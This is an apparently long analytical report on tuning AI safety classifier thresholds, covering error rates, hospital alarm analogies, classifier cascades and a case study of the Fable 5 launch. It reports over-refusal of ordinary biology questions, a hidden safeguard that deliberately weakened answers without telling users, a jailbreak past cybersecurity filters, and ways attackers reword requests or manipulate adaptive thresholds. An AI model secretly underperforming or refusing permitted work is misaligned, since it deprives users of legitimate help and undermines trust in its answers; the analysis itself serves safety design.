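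Companies often test on hard cases because easy ones reveal little. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65 to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards, resulting from work with more than 170 mental health experts. The mental health tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card Sensitive Conversations* concentrate on cases that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such tests are good for comparing two versions of a model, but their error rates are unsuitable for calculating thresholds.

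Live traffic changes as new users arrive and people find new ways to phrase things. It helps to keep one fixed test set and regularly label a fresh sample of live conversations. If results on the fixed set change, the classifier or the labelling has changed. The traffic has probably changed if only the live results are different.

An average can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 95% of harmless conversations are in English and the classifier flags 1.5% of them, but it flags 11.5% of those in other languages. The overall false positive rate is still 2%, but harmless conversations in other languages are flagged almost eight times as often as those in English. Precision can also differ between groups that have the same recall and false positive rate, if their base rates differ.

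Dobi and colleagues break down a single sample by country and other categories, which works when each category contains enough violations. In the worked example, only one or two of the 31 crises in the middling band would be in a language used by 5% of people in crisis. The company would need a separate, larger sample for that language, and labellers who speak it well enough to recognise an indirect remark about suicide.

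### What current tests measure and omit

Crisis tests mostly examine what a chatbot says to someone in danger. *DistressBench*, published in October 2026, tested 25 models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The best model met 88.4% of the clinicians' weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. When models recognised a crisis, they omitted at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time. Even so, they offered some route to human help in 94.5% of a sample of these conversations.

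Every user in *DistressBench* is in crisis, so it can't measure false alarms. It did show that one model's filter was badly aimed. The model returned no reply in 34.2% of conversations that showed a pattern of escalation, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues point out that a test that counts refusals would have recorded each missing reply as a success.

Other crisis tests include people who are not in danger. In the main test set used by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 60% of the 2,044 messages showed no crisis. However, the language model gpt-4o-mini labelled the messages and judged all the replies, and it was also one of the five chatbots tested. In the guide used by Bentley and colleagues, a false alarm counts as a minor fault. This is reasonable for one conversation, but it doesn't account for how false alarms add up over months of use.

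Long and ambiguous conversations are probably the hardest to classify, and crisis tests cover them unevenly. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues gave each chatbot one message with no history. The scored conversations in *DistressBench* have at most five user messages, though some only hint at distress. A separate set of 20 transcripts runs to about 40 exchanges each. Bentley and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, including some with users who were vague about their suicidal thoughts, but clinicians typically found the users' communication only somewhat realistic. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), an October study of how eight models respond to suicidal thoughts, acknowledges that its data may not represent indirect distress, disclosures that develop over time or multi-turn conversations.

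Precision and recall also don't measure timing, so a classifier that flags a suicidal user's last message counts as a success even if the flag comes too late to help. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured timing for a different kind of alarm, which warns that an AI agent is about to fail at a task. On three of four benchmarks, two older methods caught 81 to 100% of failures, but only just before the end. The study also used past runs to set a 10% limit on false alarms, but such a limit holds only on average, so a particular test can exceed it.

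Over-refusal tests have the opposite bias, because they concentrate on harmless requests. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried to cover both kinds of error. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set differed mainly in their target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or a protein from a toxin or an even more dangerous organism. In May 2026, refusal rates on these requests ranged from under 1% to about 95% across 19 models.

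The overall refusal rate was a poor guide to how well a model distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless proteins from its rate on the most dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh for overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's difference was 65% smaller than earlier versions', and it handled the most dangerous targets no better.

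This measure counts refusals in the most dangerous group of requests as correct, but those requests had a legitimate research purpose, so some refusals may have been mistakes. It also gives both kinds of error equal weight and does not measure precision in live use. A separate set of 15 requests with no legitimate purpose is a better check for misses, though it is very small. Eight models refused at least 95% of the attempts with these requests, and three refused almost none.

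Companies can also test whether a safety measure makes a product worse for ordinary users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* reports that users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without safety summaries, a feature for recognising risk that emerges over time. This usefully checks the quality of replies, but it doesn't measure how often the feature wrongly treats someone as being at risk.

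### Signs that people are ignoring, gaming or leaving

Even perfect figures for precision and recall would not measure how people respond to alarms. The records contain several signs that an alarm is failing, but each could also have a harmless explanation.

| Failure | Sign | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Reviews take longer | More flags, fewer staff or harder cases |
| Ignoring | Reviewers dismiss more flags | More of the flags are false |
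| Ignoring | Reviewers miss planted test cases | The planted cases are unrealistic or ambiguous |
| Gaming | Users reword a request after a block | They are clarifying a harmless request |
| Abandonment | Sessions end soon after a flag | The user had finished, or left to call a helpline |
| Abandonment | Users switch models | Price, speed or a new release |
| Abandonment | Users cancel accounts | Price, a rival product or no further need |

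The company should record time to review in two parts, how long a flag waits and how long the reviewer spends reading it. A long wait suggests that there is too much work for the available staff. A very short reading time may mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention, or that the case was obvious.

Like the override rate for medication alerts, the dismissal rate means little without an estimate of precision. A second reviewer can provide a better measure by judging a random sample of dismissed flags, mixed with other flags, without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. If the second reviewer finds many real cases among the dismissed flags, reviewers are missing dangers that the classifier caught.

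Planted test cases, like the dangerous commands Anthropic used to test permission prompts, measure the response to alarms most directly because the company already knows the right answer. They need to look like real flags, and there must be enough of them. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted cases, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. Reliably detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 cases before the fall and 200 after. But if planted cases make up a large share of the true alarms, they raise precision and may improve the response they are supposed to measure. No company should send a fake emergency to a parent, a trusted contact or the police to test their response.

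To detect gaming, staff can look for users who are blocked and soon send a similar request that passes. They then need to label a sample of these pairs of requests, since many will come from students or researchers who explained themselves better the second time. For the harmful pairs, they should calculate recall per person as well as per request. If someone is blocked twice and succeeds on the third attempt, per-request recall is 67%, even though they got what they wanted.

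Abandonment is harder to attribute to a flag because people leave services all the time. One solution is to compare users whose requests scored just above the threshold with those who scored just below it. If the threshold is 0.8, requests scoring 0.79 and 0.81 are probably very similar, so a difference in later cancellations is likely to be an effect of the flag. The comparison measures this effect only for borderline requests. It also can't show whether leaving was bad for the user, since a person who closes the chat after seeing a crisis banner may be phoning the helpline.

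### Reading a fall in flags

A fall in the number of flags a company reports is not necessarily progress. Wei and colleagues make a similar point about counts of removed posts, which can rise because there is more hate speech, more moderation or a new policy. User complaints are not a good substitute for measurement, since Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and how much violating content people saw.

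Suppose the chatbot service's flags fall from 1,799 a month to 1,400, and 620 of the 1,400 are real. Precision is still 44%, so reviewers notice only a lighter workload. Estimating the number of misses would help show whether there were fewer real cases or the classifier caught a smaller share of them.

| Estimated misses | Total crises | Recall | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 | 1,000 | 62% | The classifier is catching fewer of the same number of crises |
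| 155 | 775 | 80% | Fewer people in crisis are using the service |

In the first case, users may have learned to avoid certain words, or people may now talk about suicide differently. In the second, fewer people may be in crisis, or those who are may have moved to a service with no classifier. A sample of unflagged conversations can distinguish the first case from the second, but it can't show why the service has fewer users in crisis. To find out, the company needs to know who left and whether the classifier had recently flagged them.

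## Choosing between fixed and adaptive thresholds

A company with good measurements still has to decide whether to use the same threshold for everyone. A fixed threshold applies to every user until someone deliberately changes it. An adaptive threshold varies with the person, context, history or recent error rates. Hospitals have experimented with both for longer than AI companies have, though some of their most striking results came from choosing a better fixed setting.

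### Better fixed settings

The simplest way to remove brief alarms is to wait before sounding them. *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (Pierson, 2009) summarises a study by Görges and colleagues in which an observer spent 200 hours in patients' rooms at a Utah intensive care unit and logged 1,214 alarms. Staff acted on 23% within five minutes, ignored 41%, and did not come to the room for the other 36%. The median alarm lasted 17 seconds.

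From the recorded durations, Görges and colleagues calculated that a 19-second delay before sounding would have removed 67% of the 934 ineffective and ignored alarms, leaving about 308. If the monitor could also recognise routine care, such as washing the patient or clearing the airway, the number would have fallen only a little further, to 274.

Nobody tried the delay on patients in this study. The calculation also classifies alarms by how staff responded, so removing an alarm that a tired nurse wrongly ignored counts as an improvement. Pierson thinks a delay might be safe if alarms for a stopped heart or stopped breathing still sounded at once.

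Whalen and colleagues (2014) removed self-resetting warnings and set new heart-rate limits on the monitors in one telemetry unit, and audible alarms fell by 89%. The new settings were better but still fixed. They applied across the unit and did not respond to a patient's history or a nurse's reactions. Retraining a classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, is the same kind of change.

A before-and-after study on one unit can't show what would have happened without the change, because sicker patients, new staff or an unusually noisy starting month can also affect the alarm count. *Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* (Mammone, 2014) included a comparison unit. One neuroscience intensive care unit lowered its blood-oxygen limit and lengthened the alarm delay, and its rate of oxygen alarms fell. The comparison unit's rate rose over the same period, so a study of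 the first unit alone might have underestimated the benefit.

Nurses in Mammone's experimental unit also began preparing patients' skin and replacing electrodes daily. Alarms caused by interference fell in both that unit and the comparison unit, though the drop in the experimental unit was not significant. Without the comparison unit, readers might have attributed that drop to the new electrodes.

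A drop of 89% is probably too large to be ordinary fluctuation. But the count alone isn't enough to tell whether nurses answered the remaining alarms faster, or whether any of the removed warnings would have mattered. A unit with different patients or better initial settings might see a much smaller drop.

### Limits for each patient

Even a good default suits some patients badly. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* reports that an oxygen saturation limit of 88% with a 25-second delay would trigger 62% fewer alarms than a limit of 90% with a 15-second delay. But at any setting, 10% of patients produced more than half of the alarms.

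Fidler, Pelter and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, used the San Francisco recordings from Drew and colleagues' study to see how staff adjusted heart-rate limits. The defaults were 50 and 130 beats a minute. Staff changed them for 51% of the patients who had heart-rate alarms, after a median of 17.9 hours. They typically raised the upper limit by only five beats and lowered the lower limit by one, and alarms did not become less frequent. In one case, someone lowered the lower limit from 50 to 48, and 41 more alarms followed in under three hours.

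Larger changes might work better. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review, cites a study in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by about 15% cut nonactionable alarms by up to 43%. For an upper limit of 130 beats per minute, 15% is about 20 beats, four times the typical change in San Francisco. The review urges caution about such findings.

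Tailoring can also make a limit stricter. Fidler and colleagues consider a patient with a fast, irregular heart rhythm, similar to the patient in Drew and colleagues' study whose upper limit was too low. Raising such a patient's lower limit from 50 to 100 beats per minute would alert staff when treatment had worked.

In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) evaluated a program that helps nurses notice unsuitable limits. It prompted the nurse to reconsider a limit if, within half an hour, the same alarm was silenced five times or the patient was beyond the limit more than a fifth of the time. The program never changes the limit itself. In this study, another before-and-after comparison on one unit, the alarms it covered fell by 4.7%. The reduction was small, but a program that changed limits by itself would have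 treated repeated silencing as proof that an alarm was useless.

### Evidence that builds up over a conversation

Fidler and colleagues point out that a heart rate falling from 51 to 49 probably needs no alarm, but an abrupt fall from 90 to 51 does, even though it stays above the limit of 50. Chatbot conversations pose a similar problem. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that a single biology request can look legitimate even when the overall pattern does not. Anthropic asks researchers who design wellbeing tests to include long conversations in which the risk grows and the context shifts.

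One solution is to add up the evidence across messages. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is a real crisis, and that a user sends a type of message three times as common in crises as in other conversations. The chance of a crisis rises from 0.1% to only 0.3%. If each further message is equally suspicious and independent of the others, the chance reaches about 20% after five messages and 69% after seven.

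A threshold of 20% on this running total is fixed, but the evidence a new message needs to trigger an alarm depends on the earlier messages. At the start of the conversation, a message must be about 250 times as common in crises as in other conversations to trigger an alarm by itself. After four suspicious messages, the next one only has to be about three times as common.

Messages are rarely independent, though. A novelist who spends an evening writing a suicidal character may send dozens of messages that look suspicious for the same harmless reason, and the system would count each one as separate evidence.

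Simpler ways to combine scores have other weaknesses. Using the highest score produces more false alarms in long conversations. If each message has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, a harmless conversation of 50 messages has nearly a 5% chance of at least one. Averaging the scores can hide a clear cry for help, because one message that scores 0.95 among 19 that score 0.05 gives an average of only 0.095.

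Averaging scores over a short stretch of text is a compromise. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic developed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scores each reply as the chatbot writes it and averages the scores of successive tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, so one odd word doesn't block a whole answer. During training, the average covered 16 tokens.

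A running average, like the 19-second alarm delay, can miss a brief danger. Pierson's exception for a stopped heart applies here too, so an explicit statement of a suicide plan should trigger a response at once, whatever the average.

### A second, more careful classifier

Anthropic's system also has two stages. A classifier called a probe, which takes little compute and reads the chatbot's internal activity, checks every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier that takes more compute also checks the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. In a month-long test on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The probe's threshold can be low because crossing it does not block the user.

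A second classifier can greatly increase precision. Suppose the hypothetical chatbot service keeps setting A, which produces 950 true flags and 19,980 false ones, and passes them all to a second classifier that confirms 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 855 true alarms and 999 false ones, a precision of 46%. Setting B raises the same number of false alarms but catches only 800 crises.

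*Agentic Security* (2026) explains that if the two stages make independent errors, their recalls multiply, and so do their false positive rates. But two differently worded prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second classifier in the example confirmed half of the false flags because it made the same mistakes as the first, precision would be only about 8%.

Combining different methods reduces this problem. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Pairing the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two separate classifiers.

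The main benefit of Anthropic's cascade was that it used less computing. An early two-stage version, together with other efficiency improvements, used about four-fifths less than a single classifier that checked everything. The refusal rate on real traffic barely changed, from 0.038% to 0.036%. The final version, with the probe, refused slightly more, at 0.050%. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final version and five in 569,000 on the early one, but with counts this small, the difference could easily be luck.

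The second classifier needs its own threshold. At setting A, 4.5% of flagged conversations are crises, compared with 0.1% of all conversations. If the classifiers' errors are independent, a score that means a 1% chance of a crisis in ordinary traffic means about a 32% chance among these flags. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), which analyses a layered filter against malicious instructions, warns that when dangerous cases are concentrated in the traffic that reaches a classifier, a threshold chosen for all traffic can do worse than giving every case the same verdict.

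*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds, in which only cases whose probe scores fall between them go to a language model that uses more compute than the probe. Widening this middle band leads to more careful decisions but takes more compute. A company can use two thresholds in the same way to choose which cases go to human reviewers.

All these thresholds can be fixed. Scrutiny varies with the content of the conversation, not with who the user is, so a company can get much of the benefit of adaptation while applying one rule to everyone.

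### Different limits for different users

Some systems vary their limits by user. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will no longer give teenagers practical details about weapons or security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Software uses behaviour and other signals to estimate whether a user is under 18, and rechecks as new signals arrive. Adults mistakenly placed in the teen version can confirm their age through a verification company.

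If the software estimates a user's age wrongly, it can apply the wrong threshold. Suppose 10% of users are minors, and the software identifies 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for minors. Of every 1,000 users, 90 minors and 45 adults would get the stricter limits, while 10 minors would not. The adults can appeal if they are willing to prove their age to another company, but the 10 minors have little reason to correct the mistake.

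OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and may pause the account after several of these chats. Pausing the account makes sense if each ended chat is separate evidence of risk. But if they were all ended because of the same misunderstanding, such as mistaking a user's love of horror fiction for a fixation on violence, the later ones add little evidence. Lowering the threshold after every flag would make this problem worse, because one false alarm would make the next more likely.

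Verified professionals may get looser limits. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives them access to some Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. The August 2026 safeguards for Fable 5 still sent general users' questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. In an earlier version of this approach in 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after manually checking whether their organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure.

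Verification works largely by changing the base rate. Suppose a request is 1,000 times as common among people building a weapon as among everyone else. If one unvetted user in 10,000 has that aim, the chance that this request is malicious is about 9%. If vetting reduces the share to one in a million, the chance is about 0.1%. A system that blocks anything above 1% should block the unvetted user and answer the vetted one. The same 1% limit therefore corresponds to a higher classifier score for vetted users. Wrongly blocking a vaccine researcher may also do more harm than wrongly blocking a curious student, which would justify raising the researcher's threshold further.

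The same arithmetic could justify stricter limits for any group with a higher base rate, such as people of one nationality or speakers of one language. Harmless members of the group would then get more false alarms because of what other people do. Professional status is a fairer basis because people can apply for it with evidence and lose it through their own conduct.

An exemption also needs supervision. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that these classifiers were off for 11 months of contractor exchanges. Whatever the reason for an exemption, someone should record who has it, check how they use it and set an end date. The hospital monitors in Fidler and colleagues' study had a useful safeguard of this kind. Every limit returned to the default when a new patient took a bed.

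### Setting the threshold from a target miss rate

Two models that do the same job can need different thresholds. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested two AI models that detect fire and smoke in camera images. At a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke, and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. Keeping misses to 5% required a threshold of 0.277 for YOLOv8n and 0.420 for YOLOv5s.

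The method needs confirmed real cases that played no part in training the model, but the scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities. It has three steps:

1. Score the *n* confirmed cases and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Multiply the target miss rate by *n* + 1 and round down to get *k*.
3. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold.

With 200 confirmed crises and a target of 5%, *k* is 10, so the tenth-lowest score becomes the threshold. If a new crisis resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 201, just under 5%. With fewer than 19 cases, *k* is zero and the system has to flag everything. A 1% target raises that minimum to 99 cases.

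A threshold that meets the target can still raise many false alarms. The false positive rate was 1.2 to 3.0% at a 5% target and 6.7 to 21.9% at a 1% target, depending on the model and how Sandireddy combined its detections. The models gave no score to some real fires, so the threshold has to drop almost to zero to meet a strict target. With the standard way of combining detections, the false positive rate of YOLOv5s rose from 1.4 to 6.9%. If the hypothetical chatbot service had a classifier with these error rates, moving from a 5% to a 1% target would catch 40 more crises and raise about 55,000 more false alarms, or nearly 1,400 for each extra crisis caught.

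A model can also meet an overall target while missing a larger share of cases in some categories than in others. At the 5% target, both models missed more than 8% of the images that showed smoke but no fire, although faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire. A crisis classifier could similarly meet its target but miss many users who only hint at suicide. Sandireddy plans to test a separate threshold for each category, which would require enough confirmed cases in every category.

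Cunningham and colleagues instead started from false alarms, setting several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, two systems set this way refused 0.073% and 0.038%. A company therefore has to check any target on its own traffic and recalculate the threshold when the model or the traffic changes. The threshold is fixed between reviews if a person approves each new value, and adaptive if software updates it every day from recent errors.

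### Graded alarms

A system can show how certain it is instead of changing its threshold. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) asked 18 graduate students to use an automated aid to search X-ray images of baggage for forbidden items. A binary version displayed "Danger" or "Safe". A graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, with six students at each level.

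At 70 and 80% reliability, the students' accuracy did not differ significantly between graded and binary alarms. At 90%, they did significantly worse with graded alarms, and worse than the aid would have done alone. Students at the 70% level told Zhou that they wanted more information, even if it took longer to use. Zhou suggests that graded alarms help when an aid is often wrong, but cause confusion when people could do well by following it. The evidence for a benefit is weak, because the sample was tiny and the advantage at lower reliability was not significant.

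A safety classifier is probably closer to Zhou's unreliable aid than its accuracy suggests. In Zhou's study, 30% of the images contained forbidden items, so 79% of the binary "Danger" alarms were correct when the aid was 90% reliable, and 50% were correct when it was 70% reliable. The classifier's precision is 44% at setting B and only 4.5% at setting A. Graded alarms may therefore be worth trying with human reviewers, though Zhou tested nothing as imprecise as setting A.

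Graded alarms also work with fixed thresholds. Fidler and colleagues suggest one beep for a heart rate below 50, two beeps below 43 and a continuous alarm below 35.

### When adaptation is worth the risk

A fixed threshold is predictable and easy to audit. Testers can run the same cases every month, and an investigator can reconstruct a decision from the score, the classifier version and the threshold. An adaptive system also has to record the history and settings that applied when each decision was made. For a chatbot, this may mean storing sensitive facts about users for longer.

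Equal treatment is a more limited advantage of a fixed threshold. One threshold for everyone can still produce more false alarms in some languages than in others, because the classifier may give harmless conversations in those languages higher scores. But the cause is easier to find than when the threshold also varies, since the difference could then come from the scores, the threshold or both.

With a fixed threshold, attackers can keep rewording a request until it passes. Tightening the threshold after repeated blocks makes this harder, but attackers can manipulate an adaptive threshold too. They might send weeks of harmless requests to get a looser threshold. If the threshold depends on recent error rates, they could flood reviewers with false alarms until the system raises it for everyone.

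A subtler danger is that the system learns from its reviewers' mistakes. Suppose tired reviewers at setting B dismiss 30% of the real crises. The records would then show 560 real cases among 1,799 flags, a precision of 31% instead of 44%. Software set to bring recorded precision back to 44% would raise the threshold until about 64% of flags were real, and it would miss more crises as a result. The company might mistake the shorter queue for an improvement. Retraining the classifier on the dismissals would also be harmful, because 240 crises would be labeled harmless in the training data. To prevent this drift, the company needs labels from people who haven't seen the original decisions.

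These risks make different designs suitable for different tasks.

| Design | Suits | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | Severe actions that the company must be able to explain, such as a report to the police | A few harmless users receive most of the false alarms |
| Second classifier | Rare dangers that produce many false alarms | Both classifiers make the same mistakes |
| Accumulated evidence | Dangers that emerge gradually | The suspicious messages share one harmless cause |
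| Limits that vary by user | Verified facts that change the risk, with a way to appeal | The company is only guessing, or attackers can easily obtain the status |
| Automatic adjustment to recent errors | Minor actions with quick and reliable feedback | The feedback comes from overloaded reviewers |

A company can combine these designs. OpenAI is making ChatGPT stricter for teenagers, but its new limits on describing past mass attacks apply to everyone, regardless of age or reason for asking. For most safety classifiers, a fixed threshold with a second classifier is a sensible starting point, because it reduces false alarms without requiring judgements about the user. If a company then makes the threshold adaptive, it should keep a random group of users on the fixed one, provided the fixed threshold is already safe enough. Like Mammone's comparison unit, this group shows what would have happened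 without the change.

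## Setting the threshold for refusing or rerouting a request

The standard cut-off *c*/(*c* + *B*) applies to automatic blocks, since they work whether or not users trust them. Both *c* and *B* depend on whether the system refuses a request or reroutes it to a weaker model. Suppose that stopping a dangerous request is worth 10,000 units (*B*), while the loss from a false alarm (*c*) is 10 units for a refusal and 2 for rerouting. The cut-off is then about 0.1% for refusing and 0.02% for rerouting, so a company that reroutes requests can justify a much lower cut-off. But the weaker model may still give an attacker some help. If rerouting prevented only half the harm, its cut-off would double to 0.04%.

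In June 2026, Anthropic set a very low threshold for refusing or rerouting requests to Claude Fable 5. It faced a backlash and retrained the classifier two months later.

### A launch with most of biology blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being, because it wanted to release the model safely and soon, even if that meant overly broad safeguards.

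Anthropic's earlier biology classifiers covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company said it broadened them because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research outside that set, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Both gene therapists and someone designing a dangerous virus could use that ability. In the cost rule, *B* had therefore risen for a much wider range of requests.

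Anthropic also reported that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions, but the rate in biology sessions could be much higher. If 3% of sessions involved biology and the classifier flagged all of them, biologists would meet a fallback in every biology session, even though these would be only 3% of sessions overall. The figure also combines all the classifiers and does not separate correct flags from false ones.

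### Complaints and independent tests

Complaints began within a day. Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that customers were getting refusals to harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after the launch, though the same question soon got a normal answer. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

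Anecdotes like these can't show how often the classifier was wrong. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) measured this on eight sets of biomedical questions before the August retraining. Fable 5 refused between 8.0 and 99.4% of the questions in six of the sets. It apparently refused none in the other two, which asked about radiology images, because the refusals in the first six add up to the study's total of 1,945. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused almost none of the text questions.

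| Question set | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5's accuracy when it answered | Opus 4.8's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing exam | 17.4% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| Research abstracts | 20.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Specialist exams | 12.4% | 66.1% | 52.7% |

The last two columns show roughly how much a harmless user loses when a request falls back to Opus 4.8. The loss is tiny on licensing questions and considerable on specialist ones. The comparison is imperfect because Fable 5 answered only some of the questions, and the ones it refused may have been easier or harder than the rest.

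In this study, however, users would have got no replacement answer. Okonkwo and colleagues used Anthropic's API, the interface through which developers build on the model, and none of the refused requests was rerouted to another model. They considered this inconsistent with Anthropic's description of the safeguards. They had probably not configured a fallback, which API customers must do themselves, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The same classifier and threshold therefore did more harm to customers without fallbacks than to those with them.

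The refusal rate was highest, at 99.4%, on a set of questions about likely diagnoses of rare diseases. The refused cases included many severe metabolic disorders that children inherit. On the licensing exam, 92.3% of refusals were in the basic science part, which made up only 45.1% of the questions Fable 5 answered. The classifier seems to have reacted more to the subject of a question than to any danger in it.

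A small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, supports the same conclusion. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none of 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. With so few questions, the difference between biology and virology could be chance. But a classifier that blocks questions about natural selection at least as readily as questions about virology is filtering by topic, so its precision can hardly exceed the share of biology requests that are dangerous.

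### Hidden and visible safeguards

The angriest reaction was to a hidden safeguard. In the system card for Fable 5, a 319-page safety document, Anthropic disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, without users knowing. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Late on June 10, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about cybersecurity and biology.

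According to Anthropic's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced, a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. When it apologised, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

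A hidden safeguard that affects 0.03% of traffic can still damage trust in the rest. If 2% of Fable 5's answers disappointed users for other reasons, the safeguard would account for only about one disappointing answer in 70, but users couldn't tell which one, and AI researchers would have reason to suspect a much higher share. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned".

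A visible fallback also lets users keep relying on Fable 5, since they can assume it answered whenever they see no notice. Once a silent downgrade becomes public, they can no longer assume this. Users also can't report false alarms they don't know about, so the company loses a way to find its mistakes.

| | Refusal | Visible fallback | Silent downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a harmless user gets | No answer | An answer from a weaker model | A deliberately weakened answer |
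| What the user can do about it | Reword, complain or leave | The same, or accept the answer | Very little without knowing about it |
| Likely effect on trust | Annoyance at each false alarm | Milder annoyance at each false alarm | None until discovery, then doubt about every answer |
| What an attacker can learn | Which requests the classifier flags | Which requests the classifier flags | Much less |

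The trust row is based on one public backlash, mostly among researchers and developers, not an experiment. Ordinary users might care less about secrecy and more about getting a good answer. Still, visible fallback looks like the best choice for most requests, because it does less harm than a refusal and avoids the suspicion that a hidden downgrade creates. A company worried about people probing the classifier can show the notice without revealing the classifier's score.

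The notice also has to appear where people will look. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded switches to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Anyone who tested Fable 5 without searching the logs could credit it with Opus 4.8's answers.

### What the safety margin is for

Anthropic explains the safety margin most fully in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), using cybersecurity as the example. The classifier is meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits. It also blocks ambiguous requests, such as finding security flaws, which could help a defender or an attacker. The safety margin covers further requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

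The ordinary cost rule partly justifies a margin, which also protects against jailbreaks (attempts to get around the safeguards). Suppose a dangerous request would normally score 0.9, but an attacker lowers its score to 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 misses it, while a threshold of 0.3 still blocks it. The cost rule doesn't account for this because it depends on the score being an accurate estimate of danger. A company that expects skilled attackers should therefore set a lower threshold than the rule suggests, and can use test attacks to estimate how much lower.

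A wide margin also makes it harder to judge how serious a jailbreak is. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. According to Anthropic, the bypass only gave access to routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but other researchers could check it by running those models. If Anthropic is right, users lost access for 19 days because of a bypass that provided no new capability.

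Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company tightened its cybersecurity safeguards within three weeks of one reported miss, while biology users waited two months for relief from false alarms. AI companies, like the makers of hospital monitors, may be harmed more by one miss than by many false alarms. A safety margin is therefore likely to grow more easily than it shrinks, unless the company sets a date to review it.

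### Why rewriting the rules can reduce both errors

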